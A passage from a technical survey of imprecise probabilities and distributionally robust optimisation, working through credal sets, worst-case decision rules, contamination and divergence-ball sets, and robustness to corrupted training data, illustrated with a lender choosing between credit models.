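The philosophical case for credal sets begins with the claim that evidence can be too limited to support any single distribution. Isaac Levi held that in such cases "making a numerically determinate judgement would be unwarranted and arbitrary" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). Peter Walley, whose 1991 book popularized the term "imprecise probability", likewise thought that when information is scarce, even clever reasoning cannot identify a most probable hypothesis.

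Bayesians can reply that they do represent the amount of evidence. They give heads a probability of one half both for a coin that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses and for a coin that nobody has ever tossed, but they expect a few more tosses to change the second probability much more than the first. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this gives no reason to prefer a bet on the familiar coin. The two sides disagree about whether there is such a reason, and so about whether this is a defect.

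Levi argued that thin evidence should be represented by a convex set, one that includes mixtures of its distributions, because someone torn between two distributions should not rule out compromises between them. However, a mixture can lack a property that both of its components have. Suppose two borrowers default independently of each other, each with probability 1/3 in a good year and 2/3 in a bad one. Under an equal mixture of the two years, both default with probability 5/18, whereas independence would require 1/4. Someone who is sure that the defaults are independent therefore has reason to leave the mixture out. Adding the mixtures does not change any model's worst-case risk, so the dispute does not matter for that purpose.

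Even if the lender accepts the set, it does not follow that the lender should look at the worst case. Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose paper appeared in a journal in 1989, supplied the best-known argument for that step. They consider a person choosing among options whose outcomes depend on an unknown state of the world, and they impose five conditions on the person's preferences:

- The person can compare any two options, and the comparisons are transitive.
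- Preferences are continuous, so a small enough chance of a very good or very bad option never reverses a strict preference.
- An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- If one option is better than another, it remains better when the person mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome (certainty-independence).
- If two options are equally good, a chance mixture of them is at least as good as either (uncertainty aversion).

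They prove that preferences meet these conditions exactly when there are a utility function $u$ and a closed, convex set $\mathcal{C}$ of distributions such that the person ranks each option $f$ by

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)].$$

This rule is maxmin expected utility. If utility is the negative of loss, it is the same as minimising worst-case risk.

Certainty-independence weakens a classical condition, which allows mixing with any option, and Ellsberg's urns show why Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened it. Suppose someone is indifferent between betting on black and betting on red from urn B. Mixing the bet on black half-and-half with the bet on red gives a coin toss that decides which colour to bet on, and this wins with probability one half whatever is in the urn. Mixing the bet on red with itself leaves it unchanged. The classical condition requires the person to remain indifferent,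 but a person who prefers urn A because of its known odds will prefer the coin toss. Under the classical condition, the set would have to contain only one distribution.

Levi would have rejected the condition that the person can compare any two options. On his view, a lender whose credal set is split between Model 1 and Model 2 may have no preference between two options, which is different from finding them equally good. Uncertainty aversion is also open to doubt because it assumes caution, and a person who is happy to bet on urn B violates it without any obvious inconsistency. The theorem therefore shows that worst-case choice is coherent and which attitudes it expresses, but a lender without those attitudes can ignore the theorem.

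The theorem's set also differs from the lender's. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive $\mathcal{C}$ from a person's preferences, so it might contain distributions that the evidence rules out. They offer a second reading, in which $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem. Their conditions then support the minimax rule that Abraham Wald proposed for statistics in 1950. But we must still assume separately that the set contains the right distributions, and most of DRO's protection depends on that assumption.

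### Pessimism and arbitrary boundaries

The most common complaint about the worst-case rule is that it is too pessimistic. Model 1 has the lower risk on about 61% of the lender's set, measured by area, but the rule rejects it because of its high risk near one edge. The rule would also choose Model 2, with its constant risk of 0.25, over a model whose risk ranged from 0.10 to 0.26.

Defenders can reply that the lender should exclude any mix it finds far-fetched from the set. This is reasonable, but it makes the choice of model depend heavily on the set's boundaries. If the lender raises the lower limit for the first group from 50% to 55% and reduces the upper limit for the third from 20% to 11%, Model 1's worst-case risk falls to 0.245 and the rule picks Model 1. The lender would need unusually good evidence to justify one pair of limits over the other.

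If limited evidence can't justify a single probability, it probably can't justify a set of probabilities with sharp boundaries either, which suggests using a set of sets, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this regress and takes a pragmatic approach, adding only as much complexity as the problem needs. Bayesians face the same difficulty, since a single distribution amounts to a set with the narrowest possible boundaries.

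Making the set as wide as possible does not help the lender either. Suppose that exactly one of two hypotheses about next year's applicants is true and that the probability of the first could be anything from 0 to 1. Unless the evidence is impossible under one of the hypotheses, Bayes' rule leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged and moves the values in between continuously, so the updated probabilities again fill the whole range. A lender who starts from complete ignorance therefore learns nothing from any amount of inconclusive data. Walley accepted this as a consequence of claiming to know nothing, and noted that sets slightly narrower than the full range can give reasonable results.

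### When learning widens the set

A stranger problem is dilation, in which new information makes a credal set less precise whatever the information turns out to be. The standard example uses a coin with a painted-over face, but the lender can also run into it. Suppose exactly half of the applicants in some group will default. The lender buys a column of data from a credit bureau that uses 0 and 1 to distinguish future defaulters from future repayers without error, but the bureau has lost the key, and the lender has no idea which digit means default.

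Before seeing an applicant's digit, the lender puts the probability of default at exactly 0.5. Let $x$ be the probability that 1 means default. After seeing a 1, the probability of default is $x$, and after seeing a 0 it is $1-x$. Since $x$ could be anything from 0 to 1, seeing either digit widens the lender's estimate from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

This affects decisions. If the lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 0.9 on a default, lending without the column earns 0.05 per applicant on average. After seeing any digit, the worst case is a certain default, so a lender who decides by the worst case refuses everyone and would pay not to see the column. Wasserman and Seidenfeld point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994) that this conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.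 Their earlier paper, *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993), investigates when dilation occurs. Philosophers took the subject up again around 2010.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a similar problem about bets. A person is offered two bets, one after the other, on the same toss of a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each has a worst-case expectation of −10, so a person who judges them separately by the worst case will refuse both, even though accepting both would guarantee a gain of 5.

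The problem in both stories arises from applying the worst-case rule one step at a time, with a different worst case at each step. If the lender instead compares complete plans before seeing any digit, the plan "lend whatever the digit is" has a worst-case average of 0.05, which is better than any other plan's. Similarly, a person who compares plans for both bets will accept both. DRO also compares complete plans, since minimising $\sup_Q R_Q(h)$ fixes the model's answer to every possible file before any file arrives. The problem would return if the lender updated the whole set on each applicant's file and then looked for the worst case again.

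Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of learning agents, infra-Bayesianism, also ranks complete policies by their worst-case value. It is meant for agents whose environment is too complex to appear among their hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, so it can describe some regularities in the environment and leave the rest unspecified.

### Other ways to choose from a set

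*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares several rules for choosing with a credal set, including an optimistic one that considers only the best case. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, among them Levi, contrast the worst-case rule with two that don't always select a single option. Maximality rejects an option only if some other option is better under every distribution in the set. E-admissibility, which Levi favoured, accepts an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. If the set contains a single distribution, all three rules agree with ordinary expected utility.

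Models 1 and 2 are both E-admissible, since each is best for some mixes. Model 3, with error rates of 0.18, 0.28 and 0.53 in the three groups, shows how the rules can differ. At every mix, its risk is 0.005 above the average of the other two models' risks.

| Model | Lowest risk | Highest risk | Largest regret | E-admissible | Maximal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.30 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
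| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.065 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.2225 | 0.28 | 0.0375 | No | Yes |

Model 3 is never the best of the three, so it is not E-admissible, but it is maximal because neither of the others beats it at every mix. If the lender could also toss a coin between Models 1 and 2 for each applicant, the coin toss would beat Model 3 at every mix, and Model 3 would no longer be maximal. Schervish and colleagues show that the two rules can disagree even with such randomization when the set of distributions is not closed. E-admissibility can also depend on whether the credal set is convex, since a compromise model may be best only at an intermediate mix.

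The regret column belongs to a rule that Leonard Savage suggested in 1954. A model's regret under a distribution is the amount by which its risk exceeds that of the best available model:

$$\text{regret}_Q(h)=R_Q(h)-\min_{h'}R_Q(h').$$

Minimax regret picks the model whose largest regret over the set is smallest. Between Models 1 and 2, it picks Model 1, whose largest regret is 0.05, in a bad year, while Model 2's is 0.065, in a good year. The worst-case rule picks Model 2 instead. With all three models available, minimax regret picks Model 3, which is not the best at any mix.

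Minimax regret is less pessimistic, but its choices depend on which models are available. If Model 3 is replaced with a model whose error rates are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05, Model 1's largest regret rises to 0.08, because the new model does well when the third group is large. Model 2's largest regret stays at 0.065, and the new model's is 0.0775. The lender therefore switches from Model 1 to Model 2 because of a model that the lender doesn't choose. Many economists would consider this irrational, and it is incompatible with Gilboa and Schmeidler's fixed ranking of options. However, Nehring (2009) argues in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that the rational response to ambiguity is to seek robustness, which inherently depends on context, and that robust choices may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

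### Keeping the whole range

The developer of a model may not be the right person to decide how cautious it should be. *Imprecise Generalisation* (Muandet, 2025) proposes leaving that decision to the model's operator. The developer trains one model with an extra setting, $\lambda$, which the operator chooses later. At $\lambda = 0$ the model minimises the average risk across environments, and as $\lambda$ approaches 1 it concentrates on the risk in the worst environment. In the lender's case, the data scientists would not need to guess how much risk the bank's managers will accept.

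In September 2026, Wang and Chau's *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* went further and kept both ends of the range. The paper deals with uncertain labels. If 70% of annotators call a picture a cat, the usual approach is to train on the exact split of all the votes. Wang and Chau keep only the claim that the probability of "cat" is at least 0.7 and let the remaining 0.3 go to any label, including "cat". This gives each picture a credal set of label distributions, while the distribution of pictures stays fixed.

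Suppose a model gives the picture probabilities of 0.8 for cat, 0.15 for dog and 0.05 for fox, and the loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. The expected loss is highest, about 1.05, if the free 0.3 all goes to fox, and lowest, about 0.22, if it all goes to cat. Wang and Chau train a network with two outputs, one to minimise the highest loss and the other to minimise the lowest. Their classifier returns both outputs and all mixtures of them, and the distance between the outputs measures uncertainty. When a single answer is needed, it uses the midpoint. Wang and Chau report a good balance of accuracy and calibration compared with competing methods, and prove a bound on the midpoint's risk. The bound assumes that each credal set contains the true label distribution, but disagreement among annotators does not guarantee this.

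This method uses credal sets in two senses. It trains on sets of distributions that might have generated the data, and it returns a set that is a prediction about one picture. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) studies sets of the second kind, which often come from several models that each give their own probabilities. If three credit models put an applicant's chance of default at 5%, 8% and 20%, the credal prediction runs from 5% to 20%. A narrow range means only that the models agree. Three models trained on the same old loans may closely agree on a wrong prediction for an applicant from a group that has since begun to repay differently.

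## Contamination sets: a small share of cases may be anything

A contamination set needs only a nominal distribution and one number, the share of cases about which the lender claims to know nothing, whereas the lender's credal set needed a lower and an upper limit for each of three groups. For example, the lender might expect nine in ten of next year's applicants to resemble the old ones and have no idea what the others will be like. The statistician Peter Huber proposed this model in 1964. According to Kuhn and colleagues, he later coined the term "distributional robustness" for methods that cope with outliers, data points that don't fit the rest.

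If $P$ is the nominal distribution and $\varepsilon$ the unknown share, the set contains every distribution of the form

$$Q=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon G,$$

where $G$ can be any distribution at all. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, every event keeps at least nine tenths of its nominal probability. The lender's first group can shrink from 60% of applicants to 54% but no further, and the third can grow from 10% to 19%. Any distribution that respects these lower limits for all events is in the set. To find its $G$, subtract $0.9P$ from it and multiply what remains by ten.

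### The worst-case risk

Risk is linear in the distribution, so

$$R_Q(h)=(1-\varepsilon)R_P(h)+\varepsilon R_G(h)\le(1-\varepsilon)R_P(h)+\varepsilon\,\ell_{\max}(h),$$

where $\ell_{\max}(h)$ is the model's largest possible loss. The two sides are equal if $G$ consists entirely of cases with that loss, so the right-hand side is the worst-case risk.

Suppose the error rates within the groups can't change. The worst possible $G$ for Model 1 then consists of third-group applicants, on whom the model is wrong 80% of the time, so Model 1's worst-case risk is $0.9\times0.23+0.1\times0.8=0.287$. Model 2's worst-case risk stays at 0.25, so the lender picks Model 2.

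The result depends on the assumption about error rates. Without it, the unknown tenth could consist entirely of people whom the model gets wrong. The largest loss would then be 1 for both models, and their worst-case risks would be 0.307 and 0.325. The lender would again choose Model 1, as under ERM, because the set adds the same 0.1 to every model that can be wrong. With the zero-one loss, a contamination set can change the choice of model only if something limits each model's error rate on the unknown cases.

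### Removing cases instead of adding them

The same equation with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged defines a different set. It contains every $Q$ for which

$$P=(1-\varepsilon)Q+\varepsilon G$$

for some $G$. Here the nominal distribution is the contaminated one, and $Q$ is what remains after someone removes the contamination. No event can have more than $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ times its nominal probability under $Q$. A group that is missing from the old loans therefore stays missing, whereas the ordinary contamination set allows up to a tenth of next year's applicants to come from a group the bank has never lent to.

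The worst member of this reverse set leaves out the share $\varepsilon$ of cases with the lowest losses. The resulting risk is a conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases, here with $\alpha=1-\varepsilon$. It has a convenient formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(h)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\ell-\eta,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

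The best $\eta$ is the cut-off between the worst share $\alpha$ of losses and the rest. For Model 1, removing a tenth of all applicants, all taken from the first group, leaves group shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which contribute 0.22 to the risk. Dividing by the remaining 0.9 gives 0.244.

A total variation ball allows both changes at once. It uses the distance from Ben-David's theorem, so a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains every distribution that changes no event's nominal probability by more than $\varepsilon$. That includes all members of the contamination set and of the reverse set. To find its worst member, remove the share $\varepsilon$ of cases with the lowest losses and replace them with cases that have the largest loss. Chen and colleagues use this decomposition to give a new proof of a known formula for the worst-case risk:

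$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}(h)+\varepsilon\,\ell_{\max}(h).$$

For Model 1 this is $0.9\times0.244+0.1\times0.8=0.30$.

| Set, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Worst mix for Model 1 | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination set | 0.54, 0.27, 0.19 | 0.287 | 0.25 |
| Reverse set | 0.556, 0.333, 0.111 | 0.244 | 0.25 |
| Total variation ball | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

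So a lender who says only that "10% of the data may be wrong" hasn't said enough to choose a model. Model 2 is the safer choice if the old loans are sound and a tenth of the new applicants may be strange, but Model 1 is safer if a tenth of the old loans don't belong and the new applicants will resemble the other old loans.

### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an adversary inserts or alters training records to spoil the model. For example, a dishonest broker might give a bank invented loan histories. Careless data entry can do similar damage.

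*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) separates contamination of the training data from a change at deployment. Contamination turns a clean distribution $P_0$ into the distribution that produces the training data, and the deployment distribution may also differ from $P_0$. The paper's adversary is stronger than Huber's model allows, because it can inspect the clean sample before replacing a share $\varepsilon$ of it with arbitrary data.

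Cases with high losses should get more weight if the concern is a bad mix of cases at deployment, since they may represent a group that will grow, but less weight if the concern is corrupt records, since a record that contradicts all the others will usually have a high loss. If 2% of the records are corrupt and all of them fall in the tenth with the highest losses, a learner that minimises the average loss over that tenth is training on data that are 20% corrupt.

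Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem in *DORO* using COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 cases using ERM, CVaR and a related DRO method. Both DRO methods had lower test accuracy than ERM, even on the worst-served demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. The researchers then repeatedly trained a model with ERM and removed the 200 cases with the highest loss, until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining cases, both DRO methods became accurate and stable. This result is only suggestive, because some of the removed cases were probably genuine but difficult. A second test gave more direct support for the explanation: flipping 20% of the remaining labels barely affected ERM but made both DRO methods much worse.

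Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), combines a best case with a worst case. In every training step, it discards the share $\varepsilon$ of the batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. In terms of sets, it searches the reverse set around the training data for the distribution with the lowest worst-case risk. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes the filtering as an added "optimistic" layer. The true share of outliers is unknown, so the user has to guess $\varepsilon$, and Zhai and colleagues advise against setting it below the true share.

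Setting it high has a drawback too. Suppose the lender from the earlier example treats each group's error rate as the loss of its members and minimises the average over the worst half of cases. Without trimming, Model 1 scores 0.36 and Model 2 scores 0.25, so the lender picks Model 2. If the lender first discards the tenth of cases with the highest losses, Model 1's score no longer includes the third group and drops to 0.233, so the lender picks Model 1. That choice is right if the third group's records are fabricated, but wrong if they describe real people who will make up a fifth of next year's applicants. The losses are the same either way, so the lender has to check some of the records to find out. Trimming can also miss poisoned records, because those the model has already learned to fit no longer have high losses.

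DORO assumes that each case's loss depends only on that case. In models of how long something takes to happen, such as how soon a borrower will default, a case's loss can also depend on the other cases in the data, so sorting losses does not solve the problem. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, keep two sets of weights on the training cases. One set moves weight away from suspected outliers, and the other concentrates weight on the hardest remaining cases. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. The paper reports much better results for the worst-served groups on two standard medical data sets. When each loss depends only on its own case, the method includes the CVaR version of DORO as a special case.

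Li and colleagues use a robust estimate of a mean instead of ranking cases by loss. A small share of arbitrary points cannot move this estimate far, so it approximates what the training calculation would have given on clean data. The set of deployment distributions then stays centred on $P_0$. They prove that the error in the worst-case risk is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so cutting the corrupt share from 4% to 1% halves the bound. The number of features affects how much data the method needs but not the size of this error. The proof requires a model that applies a convex loss to a weighted sum of the inputs, which excludes neural networks. It also requires that the loss doesn't grow too fast and that the clean inputs have bounded variance.

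### When losses have no upper limit

The formula for the contamination set includes the largest loss, which is at most 1 when the loss counts wrong predictions, but many other losses have no maximum. Suppose that Scarf's newsvendor loses 3 on each unsold paper and 8 on each customer left without one, and that on 1% of days demand could be any number, however large. The worst-case average cost is then infinite whatever the vendor orders, so the worst-case rule cannot be used to choose an order. Total variation balls have the same problem. The reverse set avoids it as long as the average cost under the nominal distribution is finite, because no distribution in that set allows demand that the nominal distribution rules out.

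The vendor could set a maximum for demand, but the worst case would then depend heavily on that choice. Using the largest demand in a computer simulation as the maximum does not solve this problem. Chen and colleagues calculate that even the best order has a worst-case cost of about 2.2 times the gap between the smallest and largest simulated demand. If the demand distribution is unbounded, this gap keeps growing as the vendor simulates more days.

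Another common choice is to allow each quantity to vary by three standard deviations. Chen and colleagues show that this can fail completely when there are many quantities. For example, there might be 16 products, where each day the demand for exactly one of them, chosen at random, is one unit above or below its mean. Each product's standard deviation is then 0.25, so the permitted range is 0.75 either side of the mean, and every day one product's demand falls outside it.

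Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, define the set by limiting how far the losses of the available decisions can differ between a distribution in the set and the reference distribution. This lets them handle heavy-tailed losses, and they report good results on inventory management and on regression with corrupted data.

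### Contamination inside a calibrated bulk

Chen and colleagues keep Huber's model but confine the contamination to the bulk, a region that contains most of the data. They randomly split the training data in two and use one half to fit a score that measures how unusual a case is, such as its distance from the mean in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations. The bulk consists of all cases that score below a threshold, which they set using the other half.

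Suppose the vendor wants the bulk to contain at least a share $1-\gamma$ of clean cases, and wants to be right about this with probability $1-\delta$. With $m$ held-out cases, the observed share below a threshold may differ from the true share, so the procedure allows a margin of

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this margin is large enough for all thresholds at once. The vendor can therefore choose the threshold after seeing the scores, taking the lowest one with a share of at least $1-\gamma+r$ of the held-out cases at or below it. For $\gamma=\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 held-out cases, the margin is 0.043 and the threshold is the 993rd lowest score. The method needs at least 738 held-out cases to certify a bulk at these levels.

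The vendor then minimises

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bulk}}[\ell]+\varepsilon\max_{\text{bulk}}\ell,$$

where the expectation is the nominal average over cases inside the bulk. Demand of a billion is no longer possible, so the maximum is finite.

The risk guarantee has a separate term for extreme cases. In its simplest form, this term is the root-mean-square loss at deployment multiplied by the square root of the probability of falling outside the bulk. If 5% of clean cases and none of the contamination lie outside, and the contaminated share is 10%, the probability is 0.045 and its square root is 0.21. The extra term can therefore be as large as about a fifth of the root-mean-square loss. The vendor can't calculate it before deployment because the deployment losses are still unknown. For the same reason, the vendor can't determine the right $\varepsilon$ from the training data,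 and $\varepsilon$ also has to cover errors in the nominal distribution. Chen and colleagues choose it by validation and describe the guarantee as a structural decomposition. The guarantee also assumes clean training data, so it doesn't protect against poisoning.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues simulated a newsvendor with five products and heavy-tailed demand. They trained on 2,000 clean cases and then replaced none, 10% or 20% of the test cases with surges in demand for all five products. They tried a range of settings for each method and compared the methods by the average of the mean cost and its standard deviation. The bulk method had the lowest values of this measure when there were surges. When there were none, it was too cautious at high $\varepsilon$, but its best setting was about as good as the best competitor's. The bulk method took 1.3 seconds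 per run, compared with 1.7 to 3.6 seconds for three DRO methods based on divergence balls and 23.5 seconds for an outlier-robust method based on a transport ball.

The second experiment used California house prices. The researchers trained linear models on the eastern half of the data and tested them on the westernmost 20%, which has a different mix of coastal and inland homes. They chose each method's settings using only eastern data. The table gives errors in thousands of dollars. Its last column instead shows the average error with the settings that did best on the worst 2% of western homes.

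| Method | Average error | Average error on worst 2% | Average error with settings chosen on western data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bulk-calibrated set | 107 | 239 | 93 |
| Transport ball | 123 | 265 | 98 |
| ERM | 127 | 277 | 127 |
| CVaR | 130 | 272 | 119 |
| Ridge regression | 132 | 277 | 100 |

The bulk method was clearly the most accurate, but ridge regression (ordinary least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) came within $7,000 of it once both had suitable settings. Much of the original $25,000 gap therefore seems to come from how well eastern data can guide the choice of settings for each method.

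The shape of the bulk also mattered. Chen and colleagues used one region for a home's features and a separate range for its price. A single ellipsoid around features and price together would exclude homes whose price is unusual for their features, even if neither is unusual alone. A conditional shift would produce such homes. With the single ellipsoid, changing $\varepsilon$ had almost no effect on the model.

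The third experiment used a linear classifier to recognise toxic online comments in CivilComments. The researchers measured accuracy separately in 16 overlapping groups, each defined by an identity mentioned in the comment and the comment's true label. They combined Group DRO, a method that minimises the highest average loss among known groups, with contamination inside a bulk.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
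| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| CVaR | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Group DRO with contamination | 82.8% | 51.6% |
| Contamination without groups | 89.9% | 18.5% |

Adding contamination improved Group DRO on both measures, and restricting the training data to the bulk did not produce this gain by itself. But most of the improvement over ERM in the worst group came from knowing the groups, since contamination alone reached only 18.5%. The value selected by validation for the combined method, $\varepsilon=0.45$, looks more like a tuned level of caution than a belief that 45% of future comments could be anything. A result of 51.6% is still poor, since a coin toss would be right about half the time in every group. The classifier used simple word counts, which made the comparison between training methods easier to control but leaves open how much contamination would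 help a modern language model.

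## Divergence balls: reweighting the training data

A contamination set keeps most of the nominal distribution fixed and lets a small share of cases be anything. A divergence ball instead lets the weight of every past loan in the data rise or fall, as long as the total change stays within a limit, but it doesn't allow new kinds of cases.

### The price of a reweighting

Let $w=q/p$ be the weight that turns the nominal probability of a case into its probability under $Q$. An f-divergence is the average of a penalty on these weights:

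$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[f(w)\big],$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Leaving the data alone costs nothing, and because the weights average to 1, convexity ensures that no reweighting has a negative price. The penalty $f(w)=w\ln w$ gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(w)=(w-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence. The divergence ball of radius $r$ contains every $Q$ with $D_f(Q\,\|\,P)\le r$.

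Doubling the lender's third group gives the three groups weights of 5/6, 1 and 2, with a chi-square divergence of 0.117 and a KL divergence of 0.047.

The chi-square divergence equals the average squared weight minus 1. A rule of thumb for importance weighting divides the number of cases by the average squared weight to estimate how many unweighted cases would be equally informative. By this rule, a ball of radius 0.04 contains exactly those reweightings that leave 10,000 loans as informative as at least $10{,}000/1.04$, or about 9,600, unweighted ones.

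### Only cases already seen

If a new distribution gives some kind of case a fixed positive probability, both divergences grow without limit as the nominal probability of that kind goes to zero. Suppose 1% of next year's applicants are of a kind that made up one in a million of the old ones. That kind alone contributes about 100 to the chi-square divergence but only 0.09 to the KL divergence. If the old data contain no such applicants, both divergences are infinite, so a ball of any finite radius excludes every distribution that gives positive probability to a group the bank never lent to.

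However, Kuhn and colleagues point out that some f-divergences, including total variation and the KL divergence with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged, can stay finite when a distribution gives probability to unseen cases. Researchers who use these divergences often add an explicit constraint that excludes such cases.

The nominal distribution is usually the training sample itself. The ball then contains only reweightings of the 10,000 files in that sample, as *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) notes for the KL divergence. Next year's files will rarely match any of these exactly, so the deployment distribution is almost always outside the ball. The sample ball is still useful as an estimate of the ball around the training distribution, which does contain new files of familiar kinds.

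### The worst case under the KL divergence

Finding the worst distribution in the ball looks like a search over thousands of weights, but it reduces to a search over one number. For any $\lambda>0$, let $T_\lambda$ be the distribution that multiplies the nominal probability of each case by $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ and divides by $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$ so that the total is 1. A KL divergence is never negative, so for every $Q$,

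$$0\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,T_\lambda)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)-\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]}{\lambda}+\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big].$$

Rearranging, and using the fact that $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\le r$ inside the ball, gives an upper bound on $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$ for each $\lambda$. The bound is tight if $Q=T_\lambda$ and $T_\lambda$ lies exactly on the edge of the ball. Hence

$$\sup_{Q}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

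(If the ball is so large that no $T_\lambda$ reaches its edge, the infimum is the largest loss.) This is the dual form of the problem. Kuhn and colleagues prove a version for f-divergences in general, with one extra number to search over:

$$\inf_{\eta,\;\lambda>0}\Big\{\eta+\lambda r+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\},\qquad f^*(t)=\sup_s\{st-f(s)\}.$$

Suppose the lender allows only whole groups to change in weight, treats each group's error rate as its loss, and sets the KL radius to 0.02. The best $\lambda$ for Model 1 is then about 1.17, the worst mix is 53%, 31% and 16%, and the worst-case risk is 0.274. Model 2's risk stays at 0.25.

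*Fragility-aware Classification* uses the same mathematics without a radius. The user chooses an acceptable risk $\tau$ and looks for the model with the smallest $k$ such that $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\tau+k\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ for every reweighting $Q$ (the paper also adds a penalty on the model's coefficients). By the bound above, this condition is the same as $k\ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/k}]\le\tau$. If the lender can accept a risk of 0.26, Model 1 has $k\approx0.86$ and Model 2 has $k=0$, because no change in the mix raises Model 2's risk above 0.25.

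### Chi-square: the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the loss under $P$. Because the weights average to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mu=\mathbb{E}_P\big[(w-1)(\ell-\mu)\big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)^2]}\;\sigma\le\sqrt{r}\,\sigma.$$

The two sides are equal when

$$w=1+\sqrt r\,\frac{\ell-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

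These are valid weights only if none is negative, that is, if $\sqrt r\,(\mu-\ell_{\min})\le\sigma$, where $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss. Under this condition, which *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) also states, the worst-case risk is exactly $\mu+\sqrt r\,\sigma$. Otherwise, the formula is only an upper bound.

For Model 1, the variance of the loss across groups is

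$$0.6\times0.13^2+0.3\times0.07^2+0.1\times0.57^2=0.0441,$$

so $\sigma=0.21$. At radius 0.04 the worst-case risk is $0.23+0.2\times0.21=0.272$, with weights of about 0.88, 1.07 and 1.54 on the three groups. Model 2 has the same error rate in every group, so its $\sigma$ is zero and its worst-case risk is 0.25. The lender picks Model 2, and would do so at any radius above about 0.009. The mix in which the third group reaches 20% is outside this ball, since its divergence is 0.117, but the ball is still large enough to change the choice.

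The formula is exact for Model 1 up to a radius of 2.6. At radius 4, it gives the first group a negative weight and returns 0.65. The true worst case, with that group's weight at zero, is 0.642.

The other smooth divergences agree with this formula when the radius is small, up to a change of scale. Kuhn and colleagues prove this for bounded losses. A KL ball of radius $r$ behaves like a chi-square ball of radius $2r$, which is why a KL radius of 0.02 gave nearly the same answer.

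A learner could also penalise the standard deviation directly, but the resulting objective can have many local minima even when the loss is convex. The worst-case risk over a divergence ball is convex whenever the loss is, because it is a maximum of convex functions. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) therefore uses a divergence ball as a convex substitute for the penalty.

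### The training algorithm

At each training step, the learner computes the current model's loss on every case, finds the weights in the ball that maximize the weighted average loss, and takes a gradient step on that average with the weights held fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this even though the weights depend on the model. Under the KL divergence, each weight is proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, and a binary search finds the $\lambda$ at which the weights reach the edge of the ball. The chi-square weights have the closed form above unless it would make some of them negative.

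Neural networks usually train on small random batches. For these, *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) analyses objectives that include a penalty version, which subtracts $\lambda/2$ times the chi-square divergence instead of imposing a fixed radius. The weight on case $i$ is then

$$w_i=\frac{\max(\ell_i-\eta,0)}{\lambda},$$

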